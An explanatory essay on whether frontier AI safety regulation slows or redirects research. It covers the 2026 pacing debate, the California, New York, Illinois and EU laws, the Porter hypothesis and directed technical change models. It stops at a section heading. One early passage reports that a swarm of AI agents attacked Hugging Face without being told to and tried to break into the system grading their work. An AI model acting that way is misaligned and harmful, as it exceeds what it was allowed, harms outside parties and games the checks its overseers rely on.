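# Does safety regulation slow frontier AI progress or redirect it?

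## What is in dispute, and what "slow" and "redirect" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the few laboratories that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require these laboratories to manage the risk of severe harm from their models, and some people in industry and politics also want a US federal law. Opponents claim that such rules will cripple innovation, while supporters claim that they will push laboratories towards safety research and slow progress only a little.

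Both claims depend on dividing research into two kinds. Capability research makes AI models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, or makes the harm easier to detect and prevent. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The two kinds overlap. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a laboratory could classify the project as either, and has some reason to call it safety research if it is subject to a safety rule.

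### The argument in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. They explained that no laboratory would slow down alone because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure to keep going.

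Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and this had sped up the whole field since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target, and had tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

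His plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei wants capability research to slow, though not stop, so that safety research can catch up, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He said pacing would preserve commercial advantage and the American lead over other countries. That claim is about who is ahead rather than how fast research moves, and it depends on coordination, because no laboratory loses its place if they all slow together.

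Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all compete with him, quickly backed the essay, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was less enthusiastic. He favoured independent evaluators but said that companies must also speed up the spread of AI's benefits, and that a handful of organisations must not control it. China's Foreign Ministry answered that American companies were "fearmongering" and that China had no plans to slow down. China's refusal is a problem for the coordination argument, because a joint slowdown preserves a lead only if the pursuer also slows down.

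Critics in the United States made the same point. In the Fox Business article *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, Revell (2026) reported warnings that regulation could stifle innovation, in a debate that was also about competition with China. The centre-left think tank Third Way accepts the need for oversight but argues that punitive oversight would lead industry to "innovate elsewhere" and hand momentum to China. The federal government has worried about this for longer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the Trump administration fears that overregulation will chill AI development and has opposed state laws on frontier models. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept regulating anyway, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block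 state AI regulations* described in June 2026.

Dave Karpf, a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and he argued that regulation works by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, which is broadly similar to the supporters' case. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow, and a slowdown that holds every company in its current place does benefit the leader. He also doubted that the AI industry should police itself.

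By November Amodei had moved from voluntary steps to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supported most of the policy but disagreed about how much it would achieve. He endorsed Amodei's answer on China, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, but considered even Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Supporters of regulation therefore include people who want a modest slowdown, people who think a modest slowdown is far too little, and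 people who expect no slowdown at all.

### The rules that exist

Of the three American state laws, only California's is in force in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Start | Developers covered | Deadline for incident reports | Mandatory outside audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
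| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same thresholds | 72 hours | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Lower computing threshold, plus models that the EU designates | Varies with severity | Not in the Act itself | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

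SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly requires transparency. The text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, addresses the risks it finds, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

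Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. It must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life. The attorney general can seek penalties for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) adds that the law protects employees who report dangers or violations.

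SB 53 contains no licence, no waiting period before release and no minimum budget for safety research. The developer sets its own standard and the state holds it to that standard. The law's defenders value this restraint. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in policies that do not work, while waiting too long leaves society exposed. It says SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence about risks for future policy to use. John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually argues for free markets. He writes that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

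New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in that it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its principal owners, and requires the developer to pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

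The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law's main addition to the Californian template is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers sell frontier models across the whole country. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this outcome, which it calls "reverse federalism". The endorsement suggests that OpenAI does not expect the standard to cripple its own business, but it is weak evidence that the standard is harmless to progress in general.

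The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against intrusion. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of risk and harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current American state law. For a year the European Commission had little means of enforcing these duties, but on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

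Wider legal coverage can still leave gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether the attack on Hugging Face would trigger the European reporting duty. The most likely ground is serious harm to property, but "property" in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission has recognised this mismatch in its guidelines and offered a workaround for cybersecurity incidents.

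None of these laws requires a laboratory to do less capability research, whereas a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would. Stricter bills have been proposed, such as California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resemble existing industry practice became law. A forecast about the effect of "regulation" in general is therefore not very informative unless it is tied to a specific rule.

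### One laboratory, four outcomes

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the outcomes. A laboratory has 90 units of capability research and 10 units of safety research, where a unit might be one researcher with a year of computing power. Then a safety rule takes effect.

| Outcome | Capability research | Safety research | Paperwork | Safety share of all research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
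| Redirection with crowding out | 85 | 15 | 0 | 15% |
| Addition | 90 | 15 | 0 | 14.3% |
| Slowdown | 85 | 10 | 5 | 10.5% |
| Relocation | 90, of which 20 abroad | 10 | 0 | 10% worldwide, 12.5% at home |

*Redirection* is a shift in the mix of research towards what the rule favours, whether or not the total changes. *Crowding out* is the loss of other research because people or money have moved to the research the rule calls for. Both happen in the example with 85 and 15. Five units move to the research the rule favours, so the total stays at 100 while capability research falls from 90 to 85, or by about 5.6%.

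With 90 and 15, the laboratory uses profits or investors' money to add five units without cutting anything. The mix still moves towards safety, so this is also redirection, but without crowding out at this laboratory. If the five are researchers who left a university or a rival laboratory, however, crowding out took place there, and a study of the first laboratory alone would miss it.

*Slowdown* is a fall in the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without the rule. With 85, 10 and 5, five researchers now write compliance documents because of the rule. Their time is a *compliance cost*, meaning what a firm spends, or forgoes through delay, to meet a rule. Society may get something for it, such as earlier warning of an accident, but it gets no additional safety research. The safety share in the table's last column rises from 10% to 10.5% only because the total shrank, so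 measuring redirection by the share alone would wrongly suggest that a little had occurred.

*Relocation* is the movement of research or product releases to places or firms that the rule does not cover. Suppose 20 units of capability research move abroad. In the home country's statistics, capability research falls by 22%, from 90 to 70, and the safety share rises to 12.5%, which would look like a severe slowdown with some redirection. Worldwide, the same amount of research is being done, but the rule no longer covers 20 units of it. How easily work can relocate depends on what makes a law apply. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so it would still apply to a laboratory that moved its researchers to Texas unless the laboratory also gave up its New York customers. Work can also relocate without crossing a border if it passes to a developer whose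 revenue is below the law's threshold.

Safety regulation can therefore both slow frontier AI progress and redirect it. The 85-and-15 outcome redirects research and slows capability research, and it is roughly what Amodei asks for. Supporters who promise safety "at little cost to progress" mean the 90-and-15 outcome. Opponents expect paperwork and relocation. Two people can each claim that the 85-and-15 outcome proves them right, one because safety research grew by half and the other because capability research fell.

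All these units measure effort rather than progress. A laboratory that loses 5.6% of its capability researchers may lose less than 5.6% of its progress if it drops its least promising projects first, or more if the researchers it loses were its best. A rule might even prompt discoveries that offset part of the cost of complying with it, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis.

### Research, release and adoption

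"Slower AI" can also mean a delay at any of three stages. Researchers may take longer to build a given capability, the laboratory may hold back a model it has already built, or users may take longer to put a released model to work.

In 2026, research progress and public access to frontier models diverged. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The research had succeeded, but most of the public could not use the model. CSIS recounts that the White House then briefly considered requiring a government review before the release of such models, and settled in June on a voluntary scheme. The same month, the federal government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from both Mythos and a related model, Fable. Such a directive directly reduces the number of users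 but affects research at most indirectly.

A lower rate of progress, unlike a fixed delay, puts a laboratory further behind each year. If a rule makes a laboratory wait two months for test results before each release but leaves its researchers alone, customers get every release two months late, and the delay is still two months after ten years. The laboratory that went from 90 units of capability research to 85 would also be two months behind after three years, assuming that its progress is proportional to its effort, because it would have done 34 months' worth of work in 36 months. After ten years it would be nearly seven months behind. Opponents who cite a long wait before release are therefore describing a different effect from opponents who cite lost research, and the effect that is smaller in the first year may eventually become the larger one.

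The stages do affect each other, because a late release delays revenue that pays for research. But a laboratory that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, including to develop the next one. The acceleration that worries Amodei comes from this internal use, which a rule about release would not restrict. This is a reason for the parts of SB 53 that deal with internal use, and for his proposal of a separate speed limit.

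Regulation can slow adoption or speed it up. Rules on how hospitals or banks may use AI would probably slow adoption in those sectors. But a cautious buyer may purchase sooner if someone has checked the product, and California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by its expected benefit to public trust. Nadella's plea for AI's benefits to spread faster is about adoption. A country could slow its laboratories slightly and still gain more from AI than before if its firms and public services learned to use existing models better.

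### Compared with what?

Each definition above compares what happened with what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe the world without the rule, and before-and-after comparisons are a poor substitute. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by Amodei's account AI began to advance drastically faster around the summer. That timing is no reason to credit the law with the acceleration or to conclude that the law did not slow progress, which might have been faster still without it.

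The same caution applies to gains in safety. In SB 53, the California legislature stated that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A framework that a laboratory would have published anyway is not an effect of the law, although the law may make it more thorough or stop the laboratory from quietly dropping it later. The effect of a law is harder to isolate for embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit before any law required it. If a federal law makes them compulsory in 2027, a before-and-after comparison will show no change at those two companies. But the companies may have acted partly because they expected a law, and the comparison would miss that effect.

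Economists often estimate the missing comparison with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period. Suppose capability research grows from 90 units to 100 at a regulated laboratory and from 90 to 110 at a similar unregulated one. The estimated effect of the rule is a loss of 10 units, the difference between the two increases, even though research grew at both laboratories.

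The estimate depends on the assumption that the two laboratories would have grown alike without the rule, and it can be badly wrong if work relocates. If 20 units of work move from the regulated laboratory to the unregulated one, the first falls from 90 to 70 and the second rises from 90 to 110. The estimated loss is then 40 units, even though the total amount of work in the world has not changed.

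Frontier AI offers few good comparison groups. Only a handful of laboratories work at the frontier, and the state laws cover all those that sell to Americans. Smaller developers fall below the laws' thresholds but differ from the large ones in almost everything that matters for research. American restrictions on the export of advanced chips would distort any comparison with Chinese laboratories. SB 53 will yield public summaries of safety incidents from January 2027, but it does not require developers to report how they divide their research between capability and safety. For now, the more informative evidence comes from older industries, where regulated and unregulated firms have worked side by side for years.

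## The Porter hypothesis and its three versions

The idea that a rule can repay some or all of its cost comes from the economics of pollution. Until the early 1990s, virtually all economists believed that environmental rules reduce profits. They reasoned that a firm has already chosen its most profitable plan, so a law that rules out some plans can at best leave its profits unchanged. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, rejected this reasoning in a 1991 essay for *Scientific American*. He wrote that strict environmental rules "do not inevitably hinder competitive advantage against rivals; indeed, they often enhance it" (quoted in Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*). According to an article from the Environmental Law Institute, his evidence from trade was that countries with the toughest requirements often led in exports of the affected products.

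Porter's claim was about competitiveness, meaning how well a country's firms do against foreign rivals, so it does not directly apply to the pace of AI progress.

### Why a firm might need a push

In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that firms miss many profitable opportunities, whereas economists often assume that firms would already have taken them. Firms miss them because managers have limited attention and poor information, organisations resist change, and what suits a manager may not suit the owners. One large chemical producer believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497.

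Their best general evidence was Green Lights, a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised firms on efficient lighting. Nearly 80% of reported projects paid for themselves within two years, yet firms carried them out only after joining. This is good evidence that firms had overlooked profits, but weaker evidence for regulation, because the programme didn't require firms to do anything.

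Porter and van der Linde list six purposes that a well-made rule can serve. It can signal where a firm is probably wasting resources and could improve its technology. If it requires firms to gather information, it can alert managers to a problem without ordering them to fix it. For example, American plants that had to publish their releases of toxic chemicals often cut them. A rule also makes investment in cleaner technology more certain to be valuable, and it puts pressure on a complacent organisation, much as a strong competitor would. It protects firms that invest early from being undercut by firms that do not. Finally, a rule is necessary where innovation does not cover the full cost of cleaning up, since firms would then have no commercial reason to do it. Porter and van der Linde thereby concede that some rules will cost money on balance.

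Porter and van der Linde also claim that a strict rule can have a lower net cost than a lax one. A firm can meet a lax rule by adding a filter at the end of the pipe, which doesn't improve the rest of its process. A strict rule may force it to redesign the whole process. Suppose the filter costs $2 million, while the redesign costs $5 million but saves $4 million in materials. The strict rule then has a net cost of $1 million, half that of the lax one. If the redesign saved $6 million, the firm would gain $1 million. But if no useful redesign exists, the strict rule costs more, and perhaps nobody knows whether one exists when legislators write the rule.

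### Product offsets, process offsets and the Robbins case

An innovation offset is a gain from innovation that a rule prompts, counted against the cost of complying with the rule. Porter and van der Linde distinguish these gains from inventions that only lower the compliance cost by making pollution cheaper to treat.

Product offsets make the product better or cheaper. When the law required the electronics firm Raytheon to stop cleaning circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals, its scientists at first thought a complete switch was impossible, but they found a reusable cleaning agent that raised average quality and lowered operating costs. Process offsets make production more efficient. The chemical company Ciba-Geigy re-examined the waste water at a New Jersey dye plant to meet new standards and made two process changes that raised yield by 40% and saved $740,000 a year, though the plant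 later closed.

The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, obtained both kinds of offset. It was facing closure for violating its permits to discharge waste water from plating. An ordinary treatment system would have cost about $500,000 and satisfied only the rules then in force. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a closed-loop system, which purifies the used water and sends it back to the plating line. The company stopped discharging waste water, and its water use fell from 500,000 gallons a week to 500. The purified water was 40 times cleaner than city water, so the plating improved and Robbins rejected fewer pieces. The company also saved more than $115,000 a year in water, chemicals, disposal costs and laboratory fees.

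Once Robbins had to stop polluting, the closed loop was the better choice because it cost $280,000 less to build and saved money every year. That comparison shows only that an inventive way of complying can beat the standard way.

Porter's bolder claim requires the system to leave the firm better off than carrying on as before. Saving $115,000 a year, it would repay its cost in about 23 months. Over ten years, with future savings discounted at 10% a year, it would be worth about $487,000 more than it cost. On those figures, Robbins had missed an excellent investment until the law forced it to look for one. But some of the savings are doubtful, because the disposal costs and laboratory fees may have been partly due to earlier environmental rules, and a firm under no rules would not have had those expenses to save. Porter and van der Linde also give no figure for the time managers and engineers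 spent on the project.

### Why hand-picked cases prove little

Porter and van der Linde admitted in a footnote that no list of examples could replace careful testing across many industries. They relied on examples because better measurements did not exist, and they pointed out that nobody had assembled a set of opposing examples.

Even accurate cases can mislead, because returns to research vary widely. Suppose ten firms each spend $1 million on research to comply with a rule. One discovers a process that saves it $6 million, and the other nine save $200,000 each. Together they spend $10 million to save $7.8 million. A business writer who visits the successful firm will report a sixfold return, although the average firm lost $220,000. Ambec and colleagues credit the economist David Popp with this explanation of why some firms recover the whole cost of a rule while economy-wide studies usually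 find a net cost.

A larger collection of cases can have the same selection problem. Porter and van der Linde cite a study of 29 chemical plants by the research organisation INFORM, which found that only one of 181 measures to reduce waste had raised costs on balance. But the plants had chosen to carry out these measures, so the sample probably left out many ideas that managers had rejected as unprofitable. *Searching for the Profit in Pollution Prevention*, a later paper written under an agreement between the EPA and the research institute Resources for the Future, describes less successful projects, which foundered because of technical difficulties, marketing problems and regulatory barriers.

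### The objection from Palmer, Oates and Portney

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), economists at Resources for the Future, replied to Porter and van der Linde's article in the same issue of the journal with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They accepted that offsets exist but called them special cases, minuscule beside the cost of controlling pollution. They also argued on theoretical grounds that a profit-seeking firm would make a profitable improvement without a law requiring it.

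The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises their evidence. The United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, while the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion, or under two cents for each dollar. They argued that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms, it would be hard not to find a few that had benefited. One of Porter and van der Linde's successes was Dow Chemical, which spent $250,000 on a redesign that saved $2.4 million a year. Yet officials at Dow and three other firms in the article said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their companies.

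The same institute had already challenged the idea that regulators could find profits that firms miss. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy* points out that looking for improvements costs money, so a sensible firm stops when it expects to spend more on the search than it will gain. On Porter's account, the regulator doesn't need to know where the profits are, only to make firms look for them. But a full accounting must then include the search costs of every firm that found nothing.

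Porter and van der Linde also criticized the cost figures, arguing that industry tends to overestimate the cost of a rule beforehand, partly because it opposes the rule and partly because it assumes no innovation. During the debate on the 1970 Clean Air Act, Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law would halt American car production after 1 January 1975, but production continued. In pulp and paper, one set of rules cost $4.00 to $5.50 a ton after an industry estimate of $16.40. These are good reasons to discount alarming forecasts, including those about AI, but the pulp and paper rules still cost about a quarter to a third of the estimate.

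They also argued that American environmental rules were badly designed, and that data on them therefore could not show what good rules would achieve. That may be true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can always call a costly rule badly designed.

### How a profitable rule is possible in theory

The $10-bill objection assumes that firms maximise profit and that pollution is the only market failure. Ambec and colleagues review several models that drop one of these assumptions.

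Some models drop the assumption that managers maximize the firm's profit. An improvement takes effort from a manager now and benefits the firm later, so a manager who gives too much weight to the present keeps postponing it. Other managers avoid risk or stick to familiar routines. A legal deadline makes it harder to postpone the improvement and can leave the firm richer. Managers may also know the true cost of a new technology and exaggerate it to the head of the firm to keep some of the money. In one model, regulation reduces how much they can keep, and the firm gains if that saving is larger than the cost of complying.

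Knowledge spillovers can produce the same result even if every manager is rational. Suppose two competitors are each considering a research project that costs $10 million. Each project would bring $7 million to the firm that runs it and another $7 million to its rival, which copies the results. Neither firm will start, because it would lose $3 million on its own project whatever the other did. If a rule obliges both to do the research, each spends $10 million and receives $14 million, a gain of $4 million. This works only if the rule covers both firms. Resources for the Future objected that knowledge crosses borders, so a foreign competitor outside the rule would receive the $7 million without paying anything.

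Strict regulation could also benefit domestic firms through market power. Where a few large firms dominate a world market, a strict rule at home can commit domestic firms to research they could not otherwise credibly promise, and foreign rivals may scale back in response. Resources for the Future considered this possible but unlikely. It requires firms to compete on quantity rather than price, and a subsidy would achieve the same thing more directly. If strict rules brought such an advantage, industry would ask for them more often. Established firms can also profit from a rule that restricts output or keeps newcomers out, because prices then rise. Customers pay for that gain and it requires no innovation, so a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule will stimulate research.

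In the last of these models, buyers cannot tell a clean product from a dirty one, so they will not pay extra for the clean one, and a firm that makes it loses money. A trustworthy label or a common minimum standard can make the clean product worth selling. AI offers a fairly direct parallel, since few buyers can check a developer's safety tests for themselves.

*Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly argues that regulation is most likely to help innovation where it corrects a specific market failure, for example by moving competition towards quality, safety or trust. But firms must have a credible alternative to adopt, or the rule will only raise the cost of what they already do. The models show that a rule can pay for itself, but not how often this happens, and most of the productivity studies that Ambec and colleagues review point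 to a net cost.

### Weak, narrow and strong

The disagreement arose partly from confusion over what Porter had claimed. In 1997, Jaffe and Palmer's *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* distinguished three versions of his hypothesis, and most later studies have used its names for them.

The weak Porter hypothesis is that well-designed regulation stimulates innovation aimed at the regulated problem. Jaffe and Palmer derive it from ordinary profit-seeking, since a firm under a new constraint will look for cheaper ways to meet it. Ambec and colleagues add that the weak version does not specify whether the innovation is good or bad for the firm, and they trace the underlying idea to the economist John Hicks in 1932.

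The narrow Porter hypothesis holds that rules stimulate more innovation when they set a goal and leave the method open than when they prescribe the method. Ambec and colleagues regard this as largely a restatement of economists' long-standing preference for flexible rules.

The strong Porter hypothesis holds that innovation prompted by regulation often more than repays the cost of complying. Jaffe and Palmer note that some people had taken this to mean that regulation is a free lunch, or even a "paid lunch", worthwhile even without counting the benefit of cleaner air. Palmer, Oates and Portney attacked this strong version.

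An invented factory shows how the three differ. It has four possible plans.

| Plan | Yearly profit | Allowed by a rule that sets a pollution limit | Allowed by a rule that prescribes standard equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep polluting | $100 million | No | No |
| Install standard equipment | $80 million | Yes | Yes |
| Research a cheaper treatment | $90 million | Yes | No |
| Redesign the process | $105 million | Yes | No |

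Suppose first that nobody at the factory has thought of the redesign. Without a rule, it keeps polluting and earns $100 million. Under a pollution limit, it researches a cheaper treatment, as the weak version predicts, and earns $90 million. If the rule instead prescribes the standard equipment, which costs $20 million, the factory has no reason to do the research, as the narrow version predicts, and earns $80 million. The strong version is true of this factory only if the rule leads someone to discover the redesign, which is worth $5 million a year more than polluting.

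The example also illustrates a point in Jaffe and Palmer's paper. If the factory already knew all its plans and had chosen the most profitable one, no restriction could raise its profit. On that assumption, the extra innovation under the weak version must cost the firm more than it brings in, not counting the benefit to society of less pollution. The weak version is therefore compatible with the traditional view that regulation is costly, and evidence for it does not support the strong version.

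Some later authors use "narrow" to mean redirection without any increase in total innovation, but here it has Jaffe and Palmer's meaning. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, also distinguish the narrow version from redirection, which they treat as a "directional thesis" with its own literature.

### What each version implies for AI safety rules

Applied to AI, the weak version implies that a binding safety rule will lead laboratories to do more safety research. If the law requires tests for dangerous abilities before each release, laboratories have a reason to develop faster and cheaper tests. An opponent of the rule could accept this. But the effect should be small where a law mostly requires what laboratories already do, as California's SB 53 does with safety frameworks.

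According to the narrow version, a legal limit on how often a model may give dangerous help with a weapon should prompt more research than an order to install a particular filter. SB 53 leaves the method open, but it also lets the developer choose most of the goal. Porter and van der Linde wanted a demanding target as well as freedom of method, and they expected undemanding rules to produce minor additions rather than real innovation.

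The strong version would require safety research to earn laboratories more than the rule costs them. A tool for studying a model's internal workings might expose a fault that wastes computing power, or customers might pay more for an audited model. The comparison with pollution is weak here, because Porter and van der Linde had a physical reason to expect offsets. A pollutant is often material the firm bought but failed to use, whereas a model's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't waste the laboratory's resources. Making a model follow instructions reliably does improve the product, but laboratories already have a commercial reason to do that, so offsets are probably most common for the safety problems that least need regulation.

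Frontier laboratories also compete fiercely, and Resources for the Future argued that firms are less likely to ignore profitable improvements when competition is strong. But the same competition may leave managers little time for work that is slow to become profitable, so overlooked profits are more plausible in neglected safety research than in capability research.

Even if the strong version fails for AI, safety rules may still be worthwhile. Palmer and colleagues, who did not oppose environmental protection, wanted each programme's benefit to society to justify its cost. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that environmental rules raise production costs and lower productivity, but that their benefits to society appear much larger than the costs of compliance. An AI rule could likewise reduce laboratories' profits and still benefit society overall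 by preventing a disaster.

The weak version can also be true while total progress falls. The laboratory in the earlier example starts with 90 units of capability research and 10 of safety research. This time a rule leads it to raise safety research to 14 units and spend 6 units of staff time on paperwork, which leaves 80 for capability research. Safety research has grown by 40%, as the weak version predicts, but total research has fallen from 100 units to 94, and capability research by about 11%. A researcher who counted only safety papers would conclude that the rule had stimulated innovation.

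Jaffe and Palmer warned that extra research under regulation might be merely an "expensive diversion" from a firm's other projects, and that the supply of researchers is nearly fixed in the short run, so more research in one industry may mean less in another. Porter and van der Linde answered the worry about crowding out by saying that firms had hardly explored environmental improvements, so the returns were likely to be high, and that environmental investment was a small part of total investment in nearly every industry. In paints and coatings, for example, it was 3.3% of capital investment in 1989. Safety research may well be similarly underexplored, but the argument that the investment is small would not apply to a rule that required laboratories to move a large part of their staff.

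European evidence suggests that regulation can encourage some kinds of innovation at the expense of others. In *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, the German economic research institute ZEW studied firms whose innovation had benefited from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The share of their turnover from incremental innovations rose by 3.3 percentage points, but the share from products new to the market fell by 1.5 points because adapting existing products had used up resources. In AI, *Data-Biased Innovation* found that applicants more exposed to GDPR filed more patents on methods that need less data, while total AI patenting in the European Union appears to have fallen.

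## Economic models of how a rule moves research from one aim to another

Economists would expect a rule to have mixed effects, as the European privacy law did, wherever researchers can choose what to work on. In their theory of directed technical change, prices, policy and existing knowledge determine which kinds of technology researchers improve. A rule can therefore redirect research by changing how profitable it is to improve each kind.

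The best-known model concerns climate change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) describes an economy with a clean sector, such as renewable energy, and a dirty one, such as fossil fuels.

### How researchers choose

At the start of each period, every scientist picks a sector and tries to improve one of its machines. A scientist who succeeds gets a patent for one period. The average quality of a sector's technology then changes as follows:

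new quality = (1 + γηs) × old quality

Here γ is the size of one improvement, η is the chance that a scientist succeeds, and s is the share of all scientists who work in the sector. The two sectors' shares cannot add up to more than 1, so a scientist who moves to clean technology stops working on dirty technology. Because each improvement multiplies the existing quality, the same effort adds more in the sector where the technology is already better.

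Scientists go where they expect the larger profit. Let R be the expected profit from clean research divided by the expected profit from dirty research. Then

R = H × P^(1/(1 − α)) × L × A

H, P, L and A are also ratios of clean to dirty. H is the ratio of the chances of success, P of output prices, L of the numbers of workers, and A of the quality of the technology in the previous period. The share of a sector's revenue that goes to machines is α. If R is above 1, clean research pays better.

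In this model, research is drawn to the sector with the more mature technology (A) and to the sector with more workers (L), which buys more machines. Prices (P) draw research towards the backward sector, which produces less and can charge more. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty output when the relative price changes. If ε is above 1, the two are substitutes, and research goes to the sector that is well ahead. Fossil fuels had the head start, so without a policy the scientists in the model keep improving them until the environment collapses.

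A subsidy that adds a fraction q to the profits from clean research multiplies R by 1 + q, and a tax on the profits from dirty research can have the same effect. A safety rule could affect AI research similarly if laboratories had to do the research it requires before they could sell a model.

### What redirection costs

The arithmetic is simple if α is one third, ε is 2.5 and success is equally likely in both sectors, because R then equals A and total output equals the sum of the two quality levels. Suppose clean technology stands at 50 and dirty technology at 100, and a technology improves by 10% a year if every scientist works on it. Clean research then pays half as much as dirty research, so nobody does it. A subsidy of slightly more than 100% moves every scientist to the clean sector. Clean technology overtakes dirty in the eighth year, and the government can then end the subsidy because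 clean research pays more than dirty research even without it.

In the meantime the economy grows more slowly. Output starts at 150 and would reach 160 after a year without the subsidy. With the subsidy it reaches only 155, and passes 160 in the second year. After eight years it is 207 instead of 264. The slowdown is temporary, and growth eventually returns to 10% a year, but output remains about seven years behind the path it would have followed if pollution did no damage.

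Waiting makes the switch harder. If the government acts five years later, dirty technology has reached 161, and the subsidy must exceed 222% and last 13 years instead of eight. Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that delay widens the gap the neglected technology has to close.

### When a temporary policy is enough

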